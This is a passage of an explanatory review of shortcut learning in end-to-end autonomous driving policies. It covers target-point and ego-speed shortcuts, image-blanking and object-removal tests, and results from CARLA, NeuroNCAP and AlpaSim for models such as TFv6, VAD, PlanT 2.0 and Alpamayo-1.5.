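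The 2023 experiments had no static obstacles in the lanes, so they did not test what happens when a target point lies inside one. They also relied on CARLA's accurately placed target points. In later work on Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the median distance to the target point was 4.94 metres in the training data but about ten times that in the test, where the point also jumped ahead by tens of metres. After they changed the test software to supply target points as in the training data, UniAD's DS on ten routes rose by 6.3 and VAD's by 6.8. Low scores can therefore come partly from unfamiliar route guidance, even when the road poses no new difficulty.

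### LEAD's changes to the expert and the route input

*LEAD* started with TransFuser++ trained on PDM-Lite's driving and narrowed all three gaps in turn. The first change was a new expert, also called LEAD, whose braking depends on what the student's sensors can detect. According to Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, the expert ignores moving road users outside the camera view and stops for a moving pedestrian only once enough of the pedestrian's pixels are visible. It slows down in bad weather, beside dense rows of parked vehicles and at junctions where the view is blocked. For turns across traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles when checking for collisions, to allow for errors in estimating their speed.

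In the van example, the expert would now slow down beside every row of parked vans and stop when a pedestrian came into view, and the student could see the reason for both actions.

The table shows the DS after each change. The ± figures give the spread across three trained models, each evaluated once.

| Training set-up | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
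| New expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| GRU removed | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |
| Final TFv6 | 62 ± 1 | 95.2 ± 0.3 |

Changing the expert gives the cleanest comparison, because the student's network and the amount of data stayed the same. The two experts also drove about equally well. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and their Bench2Drive scores were 96.8 and 97.0. The student's extra 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 must therefore come from demonstrations that were easier to learn from.

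This comparison cannot show which feature of the demonstrations mattered. The new expert saw less, but it also drove more slowly in difficult places and kept larger margins. A student might benefit from that caution even if the expert could still see what was hidden behind vans. Testing this would require an expert with PDM-Lite's full knowledge and LEAD's caution. The gain on Bench2Drive was only 1.4 points, perhaps because its routes are short and leave less distance for penalties to multiply.

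Two failures remained common with the new expert. When the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke down entirely. When the point was in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered sharply towards it regardless of traffic or other obstacles. This happened even in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic, so poor visibility could not be the cause.

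Nguyen and colleagues traced part of the problem to the GRU. It received the target point after the much larger decoder had finished processing the scene, so the model had little opportunity to weigh the point against an obstacle. The GRU also affected only the path, and the target speed did not depend on the target point. A car that had left its route could therefore turn hard towards the point at an unsuitable speed. They removed the GRU and fed the target point into the decoder with the scene features. This raised the DS by 6.6 points on Longest6 v2 and 2.3 on Bench2Drive, mostly because fewer paths were broken.

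The next version received the previous, current and next target points. A single point in the adjacent lane could mean "change lanes now" or "change lanes in 50 metres", and neighbouring points help distinguish the two. Performance improved by 1.4 points on Longest6 v2, which was within the variation between training runs, and more clearly on Bench2Drive, by 2.0 points. Zimmerlin and colleagues had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points, and its average DS on short Town13 routes fell from 85 to 82.

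Nguyen and colleagues conclude that extra points help only if the network receives them early enough in its processing. The distance at which CARLA's route software moves on to the next point may matter too. Their supplement explains that the software normally does this when the car is within 7.5 metres of the current point, which leaves the following point too far ahead to be useful. They reduced this distance to three metres in training. Because they didn't test three points with the old GRU or the old distance, the separate effect of each change is unknown.

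With a weaker pull towards target points, most kinds of infraction became less frequent, but the car left its route more often because it no longer steered sharply back after drifting away. This fits the 2023 results, in which policies with target points never left the route. The shortcut had been compensating for poor recovery. CARLA ends a run when the car strays more than 30 metres from its route.

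The final version, TFv6, also has radar, more training data (73 hours instead of 40), more cameras and a retuned controller. These later changes account for about half of the total gain on both benchmarks, so the final score does not measure how much the three gaps matter.

The researchers also collected data to counter other shortcuts. In ordinary CARLA recordings, most stops at red lights are behind other cars, so a policy can learn to stop for the car ahead without using the light. The researchers lengthened the red phases and removed the cars in front. They also created junctions where every light is green and traffic keeps crossing, so that a policy can't rely on a green light alone to decide when to go. They did not measure the effect of each addition separately.

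### Performance in an unfamiliar town

Retraining with one change can identify a cause in the training set-up, as the comparison of experts did, but it doesn't show that the better-scoring policy uses the right cues in scenes unlike its training data. Tests on Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive can't show this either, because their towns and scenarios are familiar.

TFv6 did much worse in Town13 when the town was held out of its training data. Its normalised DS fell by almost three-quarters, from 14.65 to 4.04, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5 on the same routes. TransFuser++ scored 4.94 with the town included and 2.12 with it held out, so TFv6 stayed ahead, but its score went from about three times TransFuser++'s to about twice. With the town held out, TFv6 also completed less of each route than TransFuser++, 39.7% against 50.2%, although it committed fewer infractions for the distance driven. Its weaker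 pull towards target points may have contributed to the lower completion, since leaving the route ends the run, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

*LEAD* attributes most of the remaining difference between TFv6 and its expert to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, and suggests DAgger or reinforcement learning as a remedy. *OPTED* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which a privileged teacher supervises the student as it drives. It reports better closed-loop scores in another simulator, AlpaSim. The teacher still has information that the student's cameras cannot provide, and the paper suggests LEAD's approach as a possible remedy.

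### How much of the road the demonstrations cover

The expert's route also matters, because a student can learn only from the situations in the recordings. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, built a system to control which manoeuvres the recordings include. For each starting position, it finds the possible manoeuvres at the next junction and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It then checks which way the car turned and keeps the recording only if more examples of that manoeuvre are needed.

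The training set contained 448 recordings from two towns, or about 3.3 hours of driving. Even with manoeuvres balanced across recordings, 89% of the short training sequences showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second drive approaching and leaving the junction. Errors on held-out sequences were roughly twice as high for right turns as for straight driving. Kieto also discarded sequences with no clear majority direction, including some in which the car was starting to turn. Wen and colleagues gave extra weight to such frames, where the action changes.

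The policy drove for hours without a collision, including on held-out routes, and also drove in an unfamiliar town. It sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, although its training drives had started no more than 0.25 metres and three degrees off course. These are Kieto's own observations, without logged routes or failure counts. There was no other traffic, the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs during recording, and only 2% of the training sequences involved any braking, so the results are weak evidence of how the policy would handle hazards.

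The policy may have returned to the lane by following the route points it was given, as TransFuser did in 2023, rather than because of broad coverage. These 25 points ran along the lane centre and were calculated from the car's true position. The camera images also showed route markers that the recording software had drawn on the road. Kieto proposed removing the points and markers and, separately, training on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the recordings, but had not run either experiment.

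## Tests that blank or scramble the camera image

Researchers can also test a policy for shortcuts without retraining it. They blank the camera images, leave the other inputs unchanged and check how much the plan changes. If it hardly changes, the policy was not using the images in those scenes. It must have relied on the remaining inputs, usually the car's speed, its past motion and a route command.

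The result of these tests depends on the scenes used. On an empty, straight road, a driver could close their eyes for three seconds and still plan the right path. Ignoring the image is a fault only when the car should change what it is already doing.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) express the effect of an alteration T as a relative change:

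D(T) = [M(f(Ṽ, S)) − M(f(V, S))] / |M(f(V, S))|

Here f is the policy, V the clean visual input, Ṽ the altered one, S the other inputs and M the benchmark's score. Worse driving gives a positive D if M is an error and a negative D if M is a safety score. Because the formula divides by the clean score, a small absolute change can produce a large relative change when the clean score is low.

### VAD on blank images

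In the best-known early test, Li, Yu and colleagues altered the inputs to a version of VAD whose planner receives the car's speed and other motion data as well as camera images (*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, 2023). The test was open-loop and used real city driving from the nuScenes dataset. The figures below are averages over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead.

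| Input to VAD | Distance from recorded path (m) | Plans that hit a road user or object (%) | Plans that cross the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed set to 0 | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 | 9.38 | 27.0 |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, yet its planned path was only nine centimetres further from the recording. Changing the speed had a far larger effect, even though the images were intact. At a stated 100 m/s, the errors after one, two and three seconds were 113, 206 and 306 metres, roughly the distances a car would cover at that speed. (The two percentages in that row are imprecise, because many of the plans left the area around the car that the test checks.)

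The images still had some effect. The extra nine centimetres of error is a 24% increase, and the share of plans with a collision rose by 64%, though from a very low level. The speed rows also exaggerate the contrast, because the recorded path comes from a car moving at the true speed and any planner that relies on a false speed will miss it by metres. Those rows show that VAD relied more on the stated speed than on the motion visible in its images, but they don't measure the importance of speed relative to vision.

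General vision-language models have a similar weakness. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that six of these models fell below a random-guessing reference on questions about a car's current and future speed when they were given false hints about its speed.

Li and colleagues attribute VAD's behaviour partly to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is straight-ahead driving. They also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's motion data and a driving command but no images. Its distance error was 0.35 metres and its collision rate 0.37%, about the same as VAD's. Its plans crossed the road edge somewhat more often than VAD's, at 2.93%.

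Averages over test scenes that are mostly straight driving can hide situations where perception helps. In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught a simple camera-based planner to map the road as an additional task. Its collision rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns. Because turns were only 13% of the test scenes, the overall collision rate rose.

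### How NeuroNCAP stages a collision

A more demanding test would use scenes in which keeping the same speed and direction causes a crash. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses such scenes in a closed-loop simulator modelled on the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme.

Each scenario starts from about 20 seconds of nuScenes driving. A neural renderer learns the 3D scene from the recorded images and can then draw it from new viewpoints, with vehicles added, removed or moved. At every step, the renderer produces the camera images, the policy plans a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a vehicle model computes the car's next position.

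The simulator places another vehicle so that it and the ego vehicle would collide after about four seconds if neither changed its speed or steering. In stationary scenarios, the other vehicle is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane. In frontal scenarios, it drifts into that lane from the opposite direction, so braking alone can't prevent the crash. In side scenarios, it crosses the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle can brake or pass in front of it.

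A run without a collision scores 5. A run with a collision scores

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ / vᵣ)

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the car had taken no action. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested the raw plans of UniAD and VAD, without the separate step that can adjust a plan to avoid obstacles. UniAD collided in 88.6% of runs and VAD in 92.5%. Even with a stationary vehicle ahead, the rates were 87.8% and 96.2%. UniAD had detected the stationary vehicle in at least 97% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 metres, but its planner did not act on this information, so poor perception was not the main cause. A simple rule, braking for anything UniAD detected in a four-metre-wide corridor that the car would reach within two seconds, cut collisions in the stationary scenarios to 9.6%. With the same rule, the car still collided in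 every frontal and side run, so those scenarios need more than prompt braking.

NeuroNCAP's renderer can't draw pedestrians realistically, and objects very close to the camera can look distorted. The other vehicle also follows a fixed path, whatever the ego vehicle does.

### Removing and scrambling the image in Impromptu-VLA

He and colleagues tested Impromptu-VLA, an open-weight driving model introduced in *Impromptu VLA* (2025), on nuScenes and NeuroNCAP. At each step, the version they tested receives one front-camera image and a text prompt with the car's current motion and three seconds of its history. They altered only the image or the model's encoding of it, and ran each NeuroNCAP scenario 30 times. They scored more strictly than the original, giving zero to any car that left the drivable area.

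Some tests altered the image itself, while others discarded some of its visual tokens (the units into which the model encodes an image) or shuffled their positions. The table gives most of the results, with relative changes in brackets.

| Alteration | Open-loop error (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Image replaced by random noise | 0.323 (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7 |
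| Image removed | 0.333 (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3 |
| Image downsampled by 50% | 0.316 (+1.6%) | 1.473 (−5.3%) | 78.0 |
| Image downsampled by 75% | 0.318 (+2.3%) | 1.132 (−27.2%) | 83.9 |
| Image downsampled by 90% | 0.319 (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0 |
| Random 50% of tokens discarded | 0.319 (+2.6%) | 1.362 (−12.4%) | 81.0 |
| Random 90% of tokens discarded | 0.322 (+3.5%) | 1.396 (−10.2%) | 78.8 |
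| 50% of tokens discarded by importance | 0.318 (+2.3%) | 1.284 (−17.4%) | 79.0 |
| 90% of tokens discarded by importance | 0.329 (+5.8%) | 1.456 (−6.4%) | 75.5 |
| Token contents shuffled | 0.318 (+2.2%) | 1.446 (−7.0%) | 78.0 |
| Token position labels shuffled | 0.317 (+1.9%) | 1.310 (−15.8%) | 81.4 |
| Small blocks of tokens shuffled | 0.322 (+3.5%) | 1.538 (−1.1%) | 76.4 |
| Larger blocks of tokens shuffled | 0.325 (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1 |

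No alteration raised the open-loop error by more than 7.1%, or about two centimetres, while several cut the closed-loop score by more than 10%. He and colleagues conclude that interacting safely depends more on vision than matching a recorded path does. In their example, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. The car began to slow down when it had the image, but without it continued close to the path the human driver had taken in the original recording, where the lane was clear.

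That pair of runs is direct evidence that the model used the image in one scene. The averages are harder to interpret because the unaltered model already collided in 76.6% of runs, which left little room for its performance to get worse. (The 7-billion-parameter model in *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) collided in 59.4%.) Removing the image lowered the score by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, a 14.6% drop that looks large mainly because the starting score was so low. The collision rate rose by only 2.7 percentage points.

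The model's performance also didn't consistently worsen as it received less visual information. It did better with no image than with one downsampled by 90%, which suggests that a badly blurred image can mislead it. It collided less often with random noise than with the real image. Discarding half of the tokens by importance hurt performance more than discarding 90%.

Shuffling larger blocks raised the score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scene looked more complex and made the model drive more cautiously, but they don't report driving speeds that would support this. If caution alone can raise the score, a drop in score can also reflect a change in driving style. They also give no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

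### Other models react more strongly

He and colleagues tested only one model and say others may behave differently. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked the cameras of four other VLA models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The planned paths moved by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average.

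They measured the distance between a model's two plans, whereas He and colleagues compared each plan with the recording. Two plans can be equally far from the recording and still differ, for example if one passes to its left and the other to its right. But the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from the recording. For Impromptu-VLA, that sum is 0.311 + 0.333 = 0.644 metres, so removing the image moved its plans by less than 65 centimetres on average. The same calculation gives a limit of 83 centimetres for VAD.

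The four models therefore seem to depend on their cameras much more than Impromptu-VLA or VAD does. Some of the difference may come from the scenes or from how far ahead each model plans, since Manalu and colleagues averaged over the full length of each plan. A large change also does not prove that the model used the image well, because a blank image is unlike anything in ordinary driving and may simply disrupt the plan.

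### Do closed-loop tests reveal reliance on vision?

A result from another benchmark suggests that closed-loop testing may not be enough to expose a policy that ignores its cameras. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a vision-language model on about 50,000 samples of real driving from the nuPlan dataset. One version received images as well as text describing the car's motion, history and route, while another received only the text. The table gives their scores over three seconds.

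| Training inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text only | 92.92 | 92.54 |

The version without images did equally well in both tests. When Song and colleagues removed the text inputs from a version that also writes out its reasoning, its open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 54.56 and its closed-loop score from 92.38 to 79.19. Keeping the text but giving that version images from a contradictory scene barely changed either score.

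In these closed-loop runs, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and didn't respond to the car. Continuing as before is usually safe over three seconds of mostly uneventful traffic. In NeuroNCAP's scenes, the car is certain to crash if it continues as before. This difference may explain why removing the image had some effect in NeuroNCAP and almost none in Song's test.

A closed-loop test can therefore reveal reliance on vision if the scene requires a change that the car's past motion doesn't predict, and if the policy usually succeeds with its cameras working. Song's closed-loop test did not require such a change. Impromptu-VLA did not usually succeed with its cameras working, so its results only weakly support the claim that closed-loop tests reveal reliance on vision.

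### Why open-loop scores hide the shortcut

In an open-loop test, the speed and history come from a human driver who was watching the road, so a drop in speed can indicate that the driver is braking, as the brake light does in de Haan's example. The policy no longer has this hint when it controls the car itself.

A high open-loop score can also mislead when the policy does use its cameras. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which policies trained elsewhere drive through scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average rating for safety, rule-keeping and comfort. A replay of the human driver scores 91.1.

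DiffusionDrive generates several candidate paths and selects one. Its successor, DiffusionDriveV2, adds reinforcement learning on an open-loop reward. DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark on which both were trained, but over eight seconds of driving in BridgeSim it scored 29.8, compared with 43.3 for DiffusionDrive. With traffic that responds to the car, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 31.9 and DiffusionDrive scored 45.3.

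Zhao and colleagues also found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once a simulation ran longer than the policies' planning horizon. They attribute this to a mismatch in objectives. Training rates a complete plan against a fixed future, but a car on the road carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, and other drivers may react in the meantime.

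Zhao and colleagues did not blank the camera images in BridgeSim, so it does not test whether policies ignore the camera. The policies evidently did respond to their images, because the planned paths became much less accurate when simulated images of the same underlying scene replaced the familiar ones. Adapting the image features to the new appearance restored most of the accuracy, but the difference between open-loop and closed-loop performance remained.

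Without retraining the policies, they then combined this adaptation with a new way of rating the candidate paths and a rule for keeping an earlier plan unless a better one appeared. DiffusionDriveV2's score rose from 29.8 to 61.5. Much of its poor performance may therefore have come from choosing the wrong path when a good one was available. However, the new rating assumes an accurate map and knowledge of the surrounding vehicles' speeds, so better information may also explain part of the improvement.

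### Separating the scene from the car's own motion

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that network design partly causes the problem that blanking tests identify. Policies such as VAD mix the car's motion data into their top-down representation of the scene early, which makes it easy for the planner to rely on speed.

The AdaptiveAD policy has two branches. The first builds a view of the scene from the cameras, without the motion data, and plans from it. The second includes the motion data and makes its own planning decision. A final module combines the two decisions, weighting each according to the scene. An additional training task transfers detail from the second branch's view to the first's, where moving objects would otherwise look blurred.

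AdaptiveAD did better than VAD in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. On nuScenes (open-loop), its average distance error was 0.47 metres and its collision rate was 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for the researchers' re-implementation of VAD. On Bench2Drive (closed-loop), its driving score was 49.5, compared with 44.4 for VAD. Its success rate was 19.2%, compared with 16.9%, so it still failed about four in five routes.

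Most of the drop in the nuScenes collision rate came from straight driving, where the rate fell from 0.33% to 0.11%. On turns, where past motion is a poorer guide, it fell only from 0.18% to 0.16%, though a second selection of turning scenes showed a larger drop, from 0.38% to 0.28%. The separation into two branches accounts for only part of the gain. Without the supporting training tasks, it reduced the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15% but increased the distance error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres.

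Tang and colleagues then repeated the false-speed test. The numbers in brackets in the table are the changes from each policy's result at the true speed.

| Speed input | nuScenes error, VAD (m) | nuScenes error, AdaptiveAD (m) | Bench2Drive DS, VAD | Bench2Drive DS, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Halved | 3.05 (+400%) | 2.41 (+413%) | 41.2 (−7%) | 45.8 (−7%) |
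| × 1.5 | 3.22 (+428%) | 2.74 (+483%) | 22.8 (−49%) | 29.9 (−40%) |
| Set to 0 | 5.54 (+808%) | 4.08 (+768%) | 14.6 (−67%) | 19.9 (−60%) |

AdaptiveAD did better than VAD in every row, but it was also better before the speed reading was altered. In the open-loop test, halving the speed or multiplying it by 1.5 increased AdaptiveAD's error by at least as large a proportion as VAD's. In the closed-loop test, AdaptiveAD's proportional losses were smaller than VAD's when the stated speed was too high or zero, but not when it was halved. AdaptiveAD is the better planner, but it still depends heavily on its speed reading. Tang and colleagues did not blank its cameras, so they have not shown that its plans depend more on what is in the road.

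## Tests that add, remove or move one object

To find out which object a driving plan depends on, researchers run the policy on two scenes that differ in a single object. Any difference between the two plans must come from that object, apart from randomness in the policy. Blanking the cameras cannot isolate one object's effect because it removes everything in view. A drop in benchmark score is weaker evidence, because harder routes usually differ in road layout, traffic and lighting at once.

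Removing an object is also more reliable than inspecting the network. Many driving policies are transformers, which use attention weights to combine their inputs, and researchers often take a large weight on an object as a sign that it influenced the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, checked this in more than 80,000 CARLA scenes by removing each object in turn from the input of PlanT 2.0. They scored an object's relevance as

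R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δp / 1.5 m)

where Δv is the change in planned speed and Δp the average shift of the planned path. An object is relevant if R is above 1. If removing a slow car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 2 and 0.2, so the car was relevant. The two divisors are a noise floor. Listing the same objects in a different order also changes PlanT 2.0's plan slightly, and 99% of those changes were below 2.0 m/s and 1.5 metres. The test therefore misses small but real effects.

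On straight roads with one lane in each direction, the attention weights picked out a single relevant object 98.3% of the time, but they also picked out many irrelevant ones. Even at a stricter setting, only 27.9% of the objects picked out on these roads changed the plan when removed. In one junction scene, the largest weight was on a car that was already leaving, and a car crossing the ego vehicle's path was not picked out.

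A change in the plan shows that the policy relied on an object, but not whether it should have. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore add a physical check that estimates from each object's position, speed and type whether it could affect the car. They applied it to SparseDrive, a camera-based policy, on nuScenes recordings. On average, objects classed as relevant influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But in some frames, an irrelevant object shifted the plan as far as a relevant one. Removing such objects changed the usual open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

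### PlanT 2.0's list of objects

Editing an object in a camera image means redrawing part of every view that contains it, and flaws in the redrawing may affect the policy. PlanT 2.0 avoids this problem because it receives objects as a list of boxes. Each box has a position, heading and speed, and belongs to one of six classes: vehicle, emergency vehicle, pedestrian, static object, stop sign or traffic light. The list covers objects up to 50 metres behind the car and 100 metres ahead. The policy also receives a simple overhead map of the road, the speed limit, and 20 route points spaced one metre apart.

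Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's own speed out of the policy's inputs because including it made the policy drive worse in early experiments. They attribute this to causal confusion.

The policy returns a 20-point path for steering and, for speed control, eight future positions at quarter-second intervals. The controller calculates the planned speed from the distance between the third and fourth positions, so a gap of 2.5 metres means 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

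PlanT 2.0 usually drives well on familiar routes, so its failures are easier to interpret than those of a model that crashes most of the time. Its driving score was 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 74.7 on Longest6 v2, where its expert, PDM-Lite, scored 73.

### What each edit revealed

PlanT 2.0 correctly passes a standard CARLA construction site that blocks its lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the site to the opposite lane, the policy still planned to leave its own lane, which was now clear. It also changed course when the site was beside the road. When they put the site back in the car's lane and removed the cones, the policy planned to drive straight into the warning sign, as it later did in the closed-loop runs of *Fail2Drive*. The cones therefore triggered a fixed manoeuvre regardless of which lane was blocked.

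The next edit shortened the distance between the car and the obstacle. From a moderate distance, the planned path cleared the site. From closer up, the car needed to change lanes more sharply, but the policy planned nearly the same gradual curve, which cut into the obstacle.

Turning the car showed that PlanT 2.0 had learned a different shortcut, which was to treat its own heading as a sign that the road was clear. In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass. PlanT 2.0 correctly planned to wait when the car pointed straight ahead. When the researchers rotated the car towards the other lane, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming traffic was still there.

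In a fourth test, a parked car pulled out in front of the ego vehicle. Beyond six metres, the policy correctly planned lower speeds the closer it was to the car. Within six metres, it planned to drive at 36 km/h and would have hit the car.

CARLA's scripting contributes to this failure. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to the scenario, so a policy can recognise it and brake before any car pulls out. But the simulator uses the ego vehicle's speed to time the parked car's release, so braking early delays it. The ego vehicle then gets closer to the parked car before it pulls out than it ever did in the training data.

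The researchers also changed the speed limit while a pedestrian crossed the road. At 50 km/h, PlanT 2.0 planned to stop well before the pedestrian, but at 100 and 120 km/h it planned to stop closer. The policy is not given the car's speed, to prevent it from learning a different shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that it instead uses the speed limit to estimate the car's speed, and so how long the car will take to brake. A slow car on a road with a high speed limit might then brake too little, or even accelerate, to match a familiar braking pattern.

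### An expert that always drives the same way

Gerstenecker and colleagues trace most of these failures to the training data. PDM-Lite changes lanes along almost the same curve every time, so the policy can memorise the curve without learning to adapt it to the distance. PDM-Lite also begins to pull out only when the other lane is free, and the researchers kept only successful drives. As a result, a car at an angle to its lane in the recordings can nearly always continue safely. The training data included frames with small artificial shifts and rotations, which weakened the heading shortcut but did not remove it.

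PDM-Lite, the expert, also passes obstacles with very little room to spare. PlanT 2.0 sometimes scraped an obstacle by returning to its lane too early. Because both use the same controller, Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the scrapes to the planned path rather than the steering.

Two results from retraining PlanT 2.0 support their view that the data lack variety. Removing the road map from the input did not hurt the policy on Bench2Drive. Its driving score was 93.3 without the map and 92.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs, so most of those scenarios can apparently be solved without knowing the shape of the road. Leaving Town13 out of the training data, however, cut the normalised driving score on that town's routes from 28.6 to 13.4. New road layouts and traffic situations may explain the drop, as may the narrower training data, but unfamiliar buildings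 or lighting cannot, because PlanT 2.0 gets no images.

The edits are strong evidence of how PlanT 2.0 responds in the scenes tested, but weaker evidence of how often it fails, because several of the failures come from one altered scene. The explanations for the failures are less certain than the failures themselves, because nobody retrained the policy on data from a more varied expert to see whether they disappeared.

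PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects, so the edits also do not show whether a camera-based policy would fail in the same way. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect it would, since other policies learn from the same expert. TransFuser++ planned to stay in the wrong lane once the cones left its camera image, which is consistent with this expectation.

### Three questions about Alpamayo-1.5

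A policy that uses cameras could hit an obstacle because it failed to detect it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested whether this explains the failures of Alpamayo-1.5, an open VLA model from NVIDIA. The model receives images from four cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what it will do, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The study separates three questions:

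- Is the hazard encoded in the model's internal image features?
- Can the part of the model that generates paths produce a safe one?
- Does the hazard change the path enough to avoid a collision?

They define the hazard's effect on the path as

Δ(e) = D(q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e))

Here o₁ and o₀ are the observations with and without the hazard, e is the ego history, q is the resulting distribution of paths, and D measures the difference between two distributions. The ego history is the same in both cases, so only the hazard can account for the difference. In practice, the paper uses simpler measures, such as how far ahead the car planned to travel and whether its path overlapped the obstacle. If the hazard is encoded and a safe path is possible, but the hazard has too little effect on the paths, the paper calls the failure a perception–action binding gap.

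The matched scenes came from CARLA. Each pair consisted of a scene with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane and an otherwise identical scene without it. At the first six sites, 58.1% of the planned paths entered the space occupied by the obstacle, compared with 65.0% at six new sites with different layouts and appearance.

To test whether the model's image features encoded the hazard, the researchers trained a linear classifier on those features alone to distinguish scenes with obstacles from empty ones. It reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would score a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle above a randomly chosen empty one 99.8% of the time. Yet every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced an overlap. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond in many of these cases. At 8 metres, most of its paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

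Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier shows only that the features contain information about the obstacle. The path generator may not use that information. The classifier was also trained only to distinguish an obstacle from an empty road. Driving requires more information than that, because a car must brake hard if a vehicle 15 metres ahead is stopped, but may not need to brake if that vehicle is moving.

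### Ego history, images and stated reasoning

The car's planned speed may depend more on its own recent motion than on obstacles the cameras show. Cercola and colleagues took 120 real driving clips and removed one input at a time. Removing the ego history, the record of the car's recent motion, shifted the planned position along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 in another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement, which may help explain why blanking them moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by over three metres in the experiments by Manalu and colleagues.

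As with VAD's false-speed test, the ratio overstates the problem, because any planner needs the car's speed to predict its position.

The researchers also compared plans in 273 moments from real drives in which a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead. The planned distance correlated strongly with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). However, most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which even a good driver would pass without braking or adjusting speed to their distance, so the CARLA pairs are better evidence.

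Another experiment tested whether the model acts on its own explanation. The researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead in CARLA and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of explanations that included a demand to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the car planned to travel, which should have fallen, rose slightly, by 0.41 metres.

Turning the vehicle also changed the image and the free space in front of the car. A vehicle 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, turned about its centre, leaves an extra 1.35 metres of road, which may partly explain the slightly longer plan. Cercola and colleagues treat this experiment only as supporting evidence. In a separate test on the 120 real clips, swapping the explanations without changing the images moved the plans along the road less than any other change did.

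Manalu and colleagues found a larger effect when they edited the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations. Their edits moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did, which was 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The explanation therefore has some influence on the path but predicts it poorly. In 155 scenes where the unedited text indicated left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times, about as often as expected by chance.

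### Could the car have stopped?

A single plan may look worse than the resulting drive, because the model can correct itself as it gets closer. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran two closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, using reconstructions of real drives.

One test added a stationary vehicle to the car's lane, 40 metres ahead at the start. Across 24 scenes, the share of runs with a front collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a collision, 13 now ended in one.

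Whether those crashes were avoidable depends on how hard the car had to brake. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a distance d = v²/(2a). The braking needed to stop within d is therefore

a = v² / (2d)

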